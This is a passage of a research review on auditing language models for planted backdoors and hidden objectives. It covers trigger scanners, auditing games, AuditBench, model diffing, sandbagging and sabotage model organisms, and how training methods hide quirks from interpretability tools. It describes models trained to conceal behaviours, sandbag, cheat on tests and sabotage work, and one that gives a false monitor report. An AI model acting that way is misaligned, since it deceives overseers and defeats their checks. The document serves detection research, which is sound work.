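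Planted backdoors also allow finer tests on language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters to continue English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. Sparse autoencoder latents separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the latents that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the output language. Turning off certain other latents did suppress the change of language. An auditor who looked only for latents that detect the trigger could therefore have been wrong about what causes the change.

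Usually an auditor doesn't know the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner for such cases. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor, so the scanner samples text from the model, looks for leaked fragments, and checks whether any of them changes the model's outputs and attention in characteristic ways. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output.

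The scanner depends on the model leaking traces of its backdoor in sampled text, and some backdoored models rarely do. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from that model had anything to do with the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* reports that the success of existing detectors also depends heavily on how intensely the model was trained when the backdoor was planted.

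### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is. Most later work builds on the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025).

The planted objective was to exploit systematic errors in reward models, which are networks that predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers use these predictions to train language models, so a language model can learn to give answers that score well but that people don't want. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit 52 such errors and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model recommended bottled water too often.

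Four human teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). The teams spent tens of researcher-hours on the investigation (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026, *Diff Mining*).

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can start afresh each time. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13 percent of runs and often stuck to an early hypothesis. When the researchers pooled the findings of many copies, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and the data search were key to its success. However, the researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so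 its success rate on a new model might be lower.

### AuditBench

One game with one model can't show which tools work in general, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives purely positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

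The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests that had found the behaviour in PRISM-4, the assistant all the models play. The researchers then trained each model not to confess to its behaviour, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other. With 14 behaviours, these combinations produced 56 models.

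All 56 models showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama did. Concealment training also reduced how often models admitted their behaviour. In a summary of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51 percent of test prompts, and models trained on conversations did so on about 9 percent. After the stronger version of the training, the rates were about 2 and 1 percent.

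The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of them it had one other tool. At the end it named ten candidate behaviours, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted one. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each model.

The tools are either black-box, using only a model's inputs and outputs, or white-box, reading or changing its activations. Three of the black-box tools also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the investigator receives all the results.

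| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | the model continues plain text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | the model continues a reply whose first words are fixed | 51.6% |
| The same three, without a helper | | 34.5 to 35.0% |
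| Petri summaries | an automated auditor supplies notes on 50 earlier conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | a direction added to the activations pushes the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Of the four other white-box tools, one adds a different steering direction, derived from prompts that elicit confessions, and another lists the active latents of a sparse autoencoder. A third, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict. The fourth uses activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations in sentences. The published averages imply a success rate of about 38 or 39 percent across runs with these four tools, slightly higher than with chat alone.

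How the researchers had trained a model mattered at least as much as the tool:

| Planted with | Concealment training | Scaffolded text completion | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | 86.6% | 6.7 points better |
| Documents | stronger | 82.6% | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | weaker | about 31% on average for both levels | within 1 point |
| Conversations | stronger | (included above) | 3.8 points worse |

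The 31 percent figure comes from the overall average. On models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

Tools helped the investigator find one model's scepticism of AI regulation, which appears only when a conversation turns to specific laws. In the version trained on documents, with the weaker concealment, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw latents for AI governance, asked about policy and succeeded in 8 runs. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools.

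That model was also one of twelve on which the researchers had developed their tools. For example, they chose the cut-off for filtering the autoencoder's output by checking which value gave the most evidence of the known behaviours on those twelve. All twelve had the weaker concealment, so tuning may account for some of the white-box advantage in the first row of the table. Tuning may have helped the scaffolded tools too, but text completion did almost as well on documents with the stronger concealment, where the researchers had done no tuning.

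### Why good evidence may not help an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the investigator. In one test, they gave a tool's whole output to a language model and asked it for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a judge that knew the behaviour counted the outputs it considered strong evidence for it. Several tools did well on these tests but did not make the investigator more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

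One problem is that the investigator underuses a good tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried the tool. On behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in document-trained models, the investigator succeeded in only about 15 percent of runs with the plain version. It also used prefilling poorly, choosing opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

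A noisy tool can also distract the investigator from methods that work. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued those. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Petri did help with behaviours that take several turns to appear. It raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64 for a model that gives in to mistaken users, but successes fell from 60 to 37 for a model that withholds information to protect animals.

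The remaining explanation is that evidence is easier to recognise than to interpret. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that works only for the given test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed latents for the input format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more and more cheerful during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this change directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

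The judge in the second test knew the answer, so its scores are bound to favour the tools. An output about programming formats looks like strong evidence to someone who knows that the model cheats at programming. Developers can use such scores to discard tools that produce no signal, but not to determine whether an auditor with the tool will reach the right conclusion. The gap between a tool's score and its usefulness to an auditor also depends on the auditor. Haiku 4.5 is a weak investigator by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

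### Whether the ranking counts against white-box tools

The black-box tools that did best all had a helper. Without it, they did no better than chat, so access to a model's outputs in unusual formats was not enough. None of the white-box tools had a comparable helper. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracles always analysed the same 50 general prompts, and the investigator could not use them to follow up a particular suspicion. The comparison between black-box and white-box tools is therefore partly a comparison between tools with and without varied, targeted prompts. A fairer test would let the investigator choose which prompts the white-box tools analyse.

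The way the researchers planted the behaviours also favours some black-box tools. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour will tend to reproduce such documents when it continues plain text, which is presumably why text completion succeeded so often on these models and much less on the others. User sampling, which makes the model write a user's message, benefits in a similar way. The model that favours Anthropic's staff had trained on conversations with people who said they worked there, so it often wrote messages from such people. The investigator then claimed to work at Anthropic and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, without help from any white-box tool. A model that acquired a bad habit in ordinary training might have no text describing the habit to reproduce.

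Results from other models suggest the opposite. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* reports that the replicated model from the 2025 game withstands black-box attempts to expose it, and interpretability tools were key to the agents' success on the original. The autoencoder in AuditBench was also at a disadvantage because its developers had trained it on the Llama model as it was before fine-tuning, so it may have no latent for a feature that fine-tuning created.

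AuditBench shows that access to a model's activations does not guarantee a better audit. An auditor of models like these with a limited budget would do better to sample many varied outputs than to use any of the five white-box tools as the researchers configured them. Anthropic has since tested how well three interpretability tools that had helped in earlier auditing games could predict a model's behaviour, and found that they did not beat a baseline that used only transcripts.

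### Comparing a model with its original

The white-box tools in AuditBench examine one model at a time. Model diffing compares the fine-tuned model with the one it came from to isolate the differences between them.

Kocher and colleagues do this using only the scores that a model gives to each possible next token, called logits. For a token v after a text x, they compute

Δᵥ(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the original.

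They repeat this over many pieces of ordinary web text, list the tokens that gained most at each position, and count how often each token appears on the lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may raise the score of "cake" slightly even in an unrelated article. The change may be too small to affect what the model writes, but it shows up in the count. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases, without any questions aimed at them.

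The method also detects traces of the planting itself. Kocher and colleagues studied one model that had learned false facts about cakes and about comments in computer code. They sorted the tokens from this model into groups that tend to rise together. One group was about baking and one was about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents, which would not accompany a real model's faults.

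*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies two model-diffing methods to AuditBench. The white-box method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix of differences. It substantially improved on earlier methods for models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline for models trained on conversations. The black-box method exaggerates the differences in logits while the model writes, which brings out words that would otherwise be too unlikely to appear. It did as well as the white-box method, and it can use a reference model with a safety prompt instead of the original model.

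The paper takes the success of the white-box method as a sign that fine-tuning concentrates a behaviour in few directions. In AuditBench, this concentration is partly a result of the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models with adapters, which are small additions to the weights that can change each matrix in at most 64 directions. They used one adapter for the behaviour and another for concealment. Training all the weights for longer might spread the changes over more directions.

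*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether the planted behaviours were strong enough to test in 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and the confidence interval for its lead over the original Qwen lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven passed, and the paper's new detection method worked on all seven. The other six may have needed different prompts. But AuditBench's own check required only that a model exceed the original, so an investigator who fails on some of these models may be looking for a behaviour that rarely appears.

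### False alarms

An auditor can also report a behaviour that a model doesn't have, and AuditBench does not measure how often this happens. The investigator always names ten behaviours and succeeds if one is right, with no penalty for the other nine. It would also name ten for a model with nothing planted. The investigator's success rate therefore doesn't show how far to trust any one behaviour it reports, or how often it would be right just by listing common faults such as flattery.

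False reports are also hard to identify, because a fine-tuned model can have real faults that nobody meant to plant. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 audit transcripts for such faults. In about 20 percent of the transcripts, the model had added an invented user reply to its own answer. Almost all of these came from models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was an error in the training data, where on average 11.2 percent of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst affected model, the rate of invented replies on a targeted test fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent. An investigator who had reported the invented replies would have been right, but would have received no credit on the benchmark.

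To measure false alarms, testers need models without the behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models in its study of sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than one can. In the main game, one team prepared two models that sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password, and three that did not sandbag. The password let the researchers confirm that the sandbagging models still had the ability they were hiding. The other three could have odd habits, such as switching languages, that were meant to mislead the auditors.

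After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed a sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones, mainly because the harmless models' odd habits looked suspicious in transcripts. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms. In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question could restore a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes improved a harmless model too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. The harmless models were built to mislead the auditors, so the results show how bad false alarms can get but are little evidence of how common they are on ordinary models.

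Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, got a much better result on an easier task. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without teaching them to hide it from auditors, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher with two hours to read the reports and transcripts correctly identified all five models. Tossing a coin for each model would give the right answers one time in 32, on average.

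On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always recognised the other two models' sabotage in its notes on single transcripts, but it left these cases out of its overall report, and the two models' average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models. The harmless models misbehaved in minor ways more often than the Claude models that Anthropic sells, which made sabotage harder to distinguish. One harmless model, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report. The researcher put each harmless model's chance of being a saboteur above zero but below 50 percent, and would have followed up the warning signs in a real audit.

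Tests of backdoor scanners more often report a false-alarm rate. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes a low rate an explicit aim, and according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the company's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But a scanner that wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of 13. A 5 percent rate would matter in practice, because most models are presumably clean. If 10 models in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner that caught 88 percent of them and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would produce about 9 correct warnings and 50 false ones.

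The clean models also have to vary in the ways that real ones do. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares a suspect model's weight changes with those of clean models. The researchers first measured its false alarms only on models trained with a single recipe. The detector then wrongly flagged two of six clean models from a run with varied learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. Both had trained at a quarter of the usual rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed the two false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoor in that run. On Qwen, however, the alarm threshold is based on a single clean model.

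## How the training method changes what interpretability tools find

AuditBench's investigator did much better on models trained with documents than on models trained with conversations, even when the planted behaviour was the same. The results of a test with model organisms therefore depend partly on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace in a model's activations, so if researchers plant a false belief about baking with thousands of documents about cakes, a tool that outputs "cakes" may have detected only the subject of those documents. The tool might find nothing in a model that had picked up the same belief in ordinary training.

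In the essay *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) describe models in which Slocum had implanted false facts as test cases for auditors. The test was too easy because the models brought up the facts in conversations only loosely related to them, and two other researchers found signs of the facts in the models' activations before anyone had asked a relevant question. When the training data also included generic text, the models still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less prominent.

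### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured these traces in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 model organisms, most of which held false beliefs or gave bad advice. They ran each one and its original on the first few tokens of 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they computed

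δ = average over texts of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original)

at the middle layer. Differences that vary from text to text tend to cancel in the average, which leaves the shift that fine-tuning adds whatever the model is reading.

To turn δ into words, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and recorded which words came out. They also steered the model by adding an enlarged δ to its activations while it answered ordinary requests. One model had trained only on lists of numbers, which had given it a preference for cats. Its δ produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

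A GPT-5 agent tried to work out what each model had been trained on, and another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Results from δ and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Results from δ and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, but no results from δ | 39% | 1% |

For a model with false beliefs, a grade of 2 required identifying only the general topic, such as cake baking. The 91 percent figure is therefore mainly evidence that δ reveals the subject of the training data; δ reveals the planted facts much less often.

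Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by making baking words more likely all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the original model's values. This made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models. It improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of the three, as expected if the shift helps only with the fine-tuning data.

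The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace. The agent could still identify the narrow subject when the researchers compared fine-tuned models with versions from before chat training. A tool that succeeds by finding δ may therefore fail on a fault a model learned from varied data.

The trace is sometimes realistic, though. Cloud and Slocum point out that some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, and an auditor of such a model could legitimately use the trace. They also suggest a future model that tends to scheme might show signs of it even in unrelated contexts.

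Minder and colleagues found that adding ordinary, unrelated web text to 40,000 training documents about the false facts weakened the trace. Just 4,000 pieces of web text made a substantial difference, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade never rose above 2. But the models also believed the false facts less strongly. The drop in belief was large in a Llama model and much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, so weaker beliefs probably explain only part of the change. To find out how much they explain, researchers would have to compare models that show the planted behaviour equally often.

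### Seven ways to plant the same quirk

Szablewski and colleagues made that comparison in *The Model Organism Lottery*, which they published in July 2026 and expanded in October. They planted three harmless quirks:

- CakeBake models believe eight false facts about baking, for instance that a cake needs an oven at 450°F.
- ItalianFood models favour Italian dishes when the conversation is about food.
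- MilitarySubmarine models bring up submarines when the conversation is about military matters.

They planted each quirk in seven ways. Six of these fine-tune a finished model on example conversations, documents that express the quirk, or pairs of answers, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Training on pairs uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

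The seventh method, integrated DPO, plants the quirk during a model's normal training. OLMo 2, a small language model with public training data, had gone through a round of DPO on 378,301 pairs of answers. Szablewski and colleagues repeated that round with a version of the data in which less than 2.5 percent of the pairs carried the quirk. This is closer to how a model might pick up an unwanted behavior from a flaw in its developer's data.

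Training each of three quirks into two base models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with each of seven methods gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo CakeBake models with the training data in a different order, and five repeat OLMo submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

The researchers also trained 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. The teacher and student always had different base models. Most teachers were models with a planted quirk, but some were ordinary models prompted to act out the quirk. The students never saw that prompt.

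### Matching how often the quirk appears

A tool may do better on models trained with one method only because that method produced a stronger quirk. AuditBench did not control for this, so the gap between its two kinds of model could partly reflect a difference in quirk strength. Szablewski and colleagues therefore measured how often each model showed its quirk on 435 prompts about the relevant subject, with another language model as the judge. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data for the other methods until those models showed the quirk about as often as the integrated model did. The table shows the results for OLMo.

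| Quirk | Before planting | Integrated DPO | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CakeBake | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4 to 30.6% |
| ItalianFood | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2 to 14.5% |
| MilitarySubmarine | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9 to 77.5% |

On 1,000 prompts about subjects unrelated to their quirks, the trained models in the main results showed their quirk in at most 1 percent of answers. The main results leave out the submarine models trained on documents because an investigator could often guess the quirk of the OLMo versions from their ordinary answers to unrelated prompts.

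To reach similar rates on ItalianFood, the OLMo models needed from 224 to 378,301 training examples, and their learning rates differed by a factor of 20. A difference between two training methods in this study could therefore come from the settings needed to match the rates as well as from the type of data. Because the rates are similar, a stronger quirk can't easily explain it, and that was the explanation the researchers most wanted to exclude.

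### The four tools

In the main experiments, every tool analysed the difference between a quirky model's activations and those of the earlier version that all the compared models were trained from.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples, such as inferring a chatbot's instructions from its activations or predicting the words just before or after a passage. A user writes a question with placeholder tokens, and the software adds the activation vector v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

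h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Karvonen and colleagues tested an interpretability tool called an oracle on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. General chat made up 90 percent of those models' training data, to reduce traces of narrow training. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool.

Szablewski and colleagues made the task harder by assuming the auditor does not know what kind of secret to look for. They asked the oracle only to describe the information in the activations. Another language model read 250 descriptions at a time and guessed the quirk. Accuracy was the share of guesses a judge accepted. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that. This is less of a problem here because the text had nothing to do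 with the quirks.

The activation steering experiments used the method of Minder and colleagues. One language model compared steered and unsteered answers to guess the quirk, and a second graded the guess.

The logit lens takes a shortcut through the network. A language model multiplies its final activations by a matrix W to get a score for every token. The lens applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

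scores = W · norm(h),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for changes between layers:

scores = W · norm(Jh).

Here J is the derivative of the final activations with respect to h, averaged over many token positions and a thousand prompts. Its entries are sensitivities, like those in the matrix for the Lorenz system. The standard version can find only concepts named by a single token. In a model trained to write malicious code, it found "secretly" and "trick".

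For both lenses, the researchers added up the probabilities of quirk-related words among the top 100. The judge knew the quirk, as in one of AuditBench's tests, so these scores don't show whether an auditor would have recognised the evidence.

To see how high scores could get by chance, the researchers also applied each quirk's judge to models with a different quirk. Sparse autoencoders failed this check. On unrelated prompts, they scored above chance on only one of the twelve Gemma models tested.

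### Harder models at the same quirk rate

The activation oracles did far better on some kinds of model than on others.

| Models | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Trained with integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

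Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest score with oracles and steering for nearly every quirk on both base models. Because it is the most realistic of the seven training methods, this suggests that these tools may struggle to find naturally acquired faults. Logit-lens scores for ItalianFood did not follow the pattern.

Distillation made quirks even harder to find on average, although the students showed them about as often as their teachers did. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data have an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, whereas a student learns from answers in the teacher's normal style. The researchers also kept teacher answers that did not show the quirk, so most of the food answers in the ItalianFood students' data were probably unremarkable. But distillation doesn't always hide a quirk, since oracle accuracy was relatively high for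 students whose teachers got the quirk only from a prompt. Some of those students also showed the quirk on unrelated subjects or revealed it in ordinary answers, so their scores are hard to compare with the rest.

### Mixing in unrelated data

Mixing had no consistent effect on how hard quirks were to find once the rates matched. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, it substantially lowered oracle accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Among distilled students, it lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on average when the teacher had trained on conversations, but raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had trained on documents.

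These results cast doubt on mixing as a general remedy, but they don't refute Minder and colleagues, who mainly measured the trace itself, on false facts planted with documents. The eight comparisons cover three kinds of training data and use a different tool. Three of the eight involve CakeBake, which the tools rarely detected in any version, so there was little accuracy for mixing to reduce. Matching the rates also meant changing other settings. For ItalianFood with DPO, for example, the mixed model was trained on 256 examples, while the unmixed one was trained on 2,560 at a tenth of the learning rate. About 36 percent of the unrelated chat data were also duplicates, which made the mixture less varied than intended.

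### Rankings that change

A training method that hid one quirk well often did not hide another. The ranking of training methods also changed with the base model, especially for CakeBake, although the ItalianFood rankings were largely similar on OLMo and Gemma. Submarine models trained on newly generated data were generally harder to interpret than the originals, and the training methods ranked differently.

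Even the choice of layer can reverse a ranking. The table shows the total probability that the logit lens gave to submarine-related words in the last two layers of OLMo.

| Training method | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations, unmixed | 0.003 | 0.687 |

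Unmixed conversations gave the lowest score in one layer and the highest in the next. In the main results, the researchers reported each model's best layer, but an auditor who didn't know the quirk could not tell which layer that was.

Access to an earlier version of the model also affects the results. Oracle accuracy on ItalianFood varied widely across training methods when an earlier version was available, but was roughly the same for all of them when it wasn't. The tools generally did best when they could compare the two versions, but an auditor of a frontier model may have no suitable earlier version.

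The order of the training data, by contrast, made little difference. The three sets of CakeBake models gave similar results, so the differences between methods are probably not just luck. This check would be more convincing on a quirk that the tools could find more often.

### Models that training has damaged

Fine-tuning can also harm a model in ways that affect a test. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that planting a behaviour may make a model less coherent and less capable. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models often contradict themselves when asked the same thing repeatedly, while frontier models score highly for consistency on the same measure.

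Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the OLMo models from the Lottery. The logit lens revealed more about a quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and their conversational ability (0.61). Damage from training can also make a model hard to interpret, so more realistic models may not always be harder to interpret.

The relationship was less consistent in the researchers' own medical models. Among models with a racial bias, the Jacobian lens tended to reveal more about the bias when the model had better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it tended to reveal less when the model had better conversational ability (correlation −0.40). All these results are correlations, so they don't show that preserving a model's abilities changes what a tool can find.

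Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is a specific reason to do so, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Their advice differs partly because they studied different models. The medical models already had almost no readable trace, and mixing only made their written reasoning less natural. In one version, bulleted lists appeared in 11.1 percent of the reasoning, compared with 1.5 percent for the original model. Some CakeBake models trained on documents did have a clear trace, so it makes sense to measure the trace before deciding whether to mix.

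Their alternative is to average the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_fine-tuned.

In a model biased by patients' age, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent, while the model's medical accuracy and reasoning style moved back towards the original model's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias appeared too rarely for a useful test.

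### Which earlier results still hold

The Lottery's models have only about a billion parameters, and their quirks are harmless, such as a fondness for submarines. Larger models may represent a planted behaviour differently, and deliberate deception might involve more than these quirks do. The tools may also improve with scale, because an activation oracle is normally a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. Integrated DPO changes only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but they have not tested this.

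They recommend testing every tool on several quirks, training methods, data mixtures and base models, and matching and publishing the quirk rates. They would also include students of DPO-trained teachers, which are about as hard to interpret as the integrated models and much cheaper to make. These precautions are sensible, but a varied collection of artificial models could still lack whatever makes a real fault hard to find.

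Earlier successes on model organisms, such as the 2025 auditing game, still show that a tool can find a particular behaviour planted in a particular way. Their success rates should not be taken as estimates for other models, and AuditBench's ranking of tools might change with other training methods. AuditBench's finding that good evidence often fails to help an investigator is better supported, because it comes from comparing a tool's output with the investigator's success on the same models. A tool's failure on a model with an obvious trace is also informative, unless training has damaged the model so much that an undamaged one would be easier to interpret.

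The way researchers build a test case can change the result. The Lottery gives clearer evidence of this than the changed rankings of the two climate benchmarks, because it kept the quirk, its frequency and the base model nearly constant. Some failures in the climate benchmarks followed from a method's formula, but no such formula predicts what an activation oracle will report, so researchers have to test the oracle again on each new kind of model.

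## Checking synthetic results against real systems

All the models in the Lottery are artificial, even those whose quirks come closest to naturally acquired ones. Researchers need some real cases to check whether scores on these models hold for real systems. Weather and climate scientists have faced this problem for decades, because they often test their methods on simulated worlds first.

### Twin experiments and the inverse crime

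To find out whether a proposed satellite would improve weather forecasts, researchers can run an observing-system simulation experiment. They let one weather model run freely and treat its weather as the truth. They calculate what the satellite would have measured, add realistic errors, and give the measurements to a forecasting system. Because they know the true weather everywhere, they can score the forecasts exactly.

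The score depends on which model makes the forecasts. An identical twin experiment uses the same model that produced the synthetic truth, while a fraternal twin experiment uses a variant of it, such as one with a coarser grid. Using a forecasting model from another institution makes the test stricter, although separate weather models still share many equations and approximations.

An example with a single number shows why identical-twin experiments are too easy a test. A researcher wants to infer yesterday's temperature anomaly x from today's anomaly y, using a model in which half of an anomaly survives each day, so y = 0.5x. The researcher creates test data with the same model, setting x to 8 to get y = 4. Doubling 4 then recovers 8 exactly. But if 60 percent of an anomaly survives in the real ocean, today's value is 4.8 and the method infers 9.6. With measurement errors of about 0.1, the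 twin experiment would show errors of about 0.2, while the real error is about 1.6. Repeating the twin experiment would never reveal this difference. Mathematicians use the term "inverse crime" for generating data with a model and then working backwards from the data with the same model.

Some known-answer tests in interpretability come close to this, such as tests of sparse autoencoders on sparse sums. The networks in InterpBench are trained to keep the same output when parts outside the planted circuit are patched. ACDC finds circuits by patching, so this training may partly explain why it did so well on those networks.

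Forecasters calibrate the simulated score using an instrument that already exists. They withhold that instrument's real observations from a forecasting system and record how much the forecasts worsen, then do the same with its simulated observations. If withholding the instrument raises the error by 5 percent in reality and 10 percent in the simulation, the simulation probably exaggerates the value of the proposed satellite too. They can then make the simulated errors more realistic and repeat the test.

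Climate scientists have a similar test for reconstructions of past temperatures. In most places, thermometer records cover only the last 150 years or so, so researchers estimate earlier temperatures from proxies such as tree rings and corals. In a pseudoproxy experiment, they take a long climate simulation, add noise to its temperatures to imitate proxies, and give the reconstruction method only the noisy series and the simulation's most recent temperatures. They then compare the reconstruction with the simulated temperatures from earlier centuries.

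Such an experiment can expose a fault that must also affect real reconstructions. Let a proxy be p = T + noise, where the noise is independent of the temperature T and has the same variance. A regression that predicts T from p has the slope

variance of T / (variance of T + variance of noise) = 1/2.

If a century was 1°C colder than average, the noise largely cancels and the proxy averages about −1, but the regression reconstructs a cooling of only 0.5°C. Real tree rings are also noisy, so they cause the same shrinkage. Success in this experiment would be less informative than this failure, because real trees also respond to rainfall and their errors can persist for decades.

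### A simulated fluid with a matched reference

Researchers can compare the sensitivities of a neural network that forecasts the weather with those of a physical model. They get the physical model's sensitivities from its adjoint, a program that computes the derivative of one forecast quantity with respect to every input in a single backward pass. Software computes a neural network's gradient in the same way.

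Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, first made this comparison on a simulated fluid heated from below and cooled from above. They trained four networks with different designs on 50 simulations and tested them on 20 others. The reference came from the adjoint of the simulator that produced the training data. Using the same simulator is an advantage here because the comparison tests whether the networks learned how it responds to disturbances. Their training data included only the simulator's states, not its derivatives.

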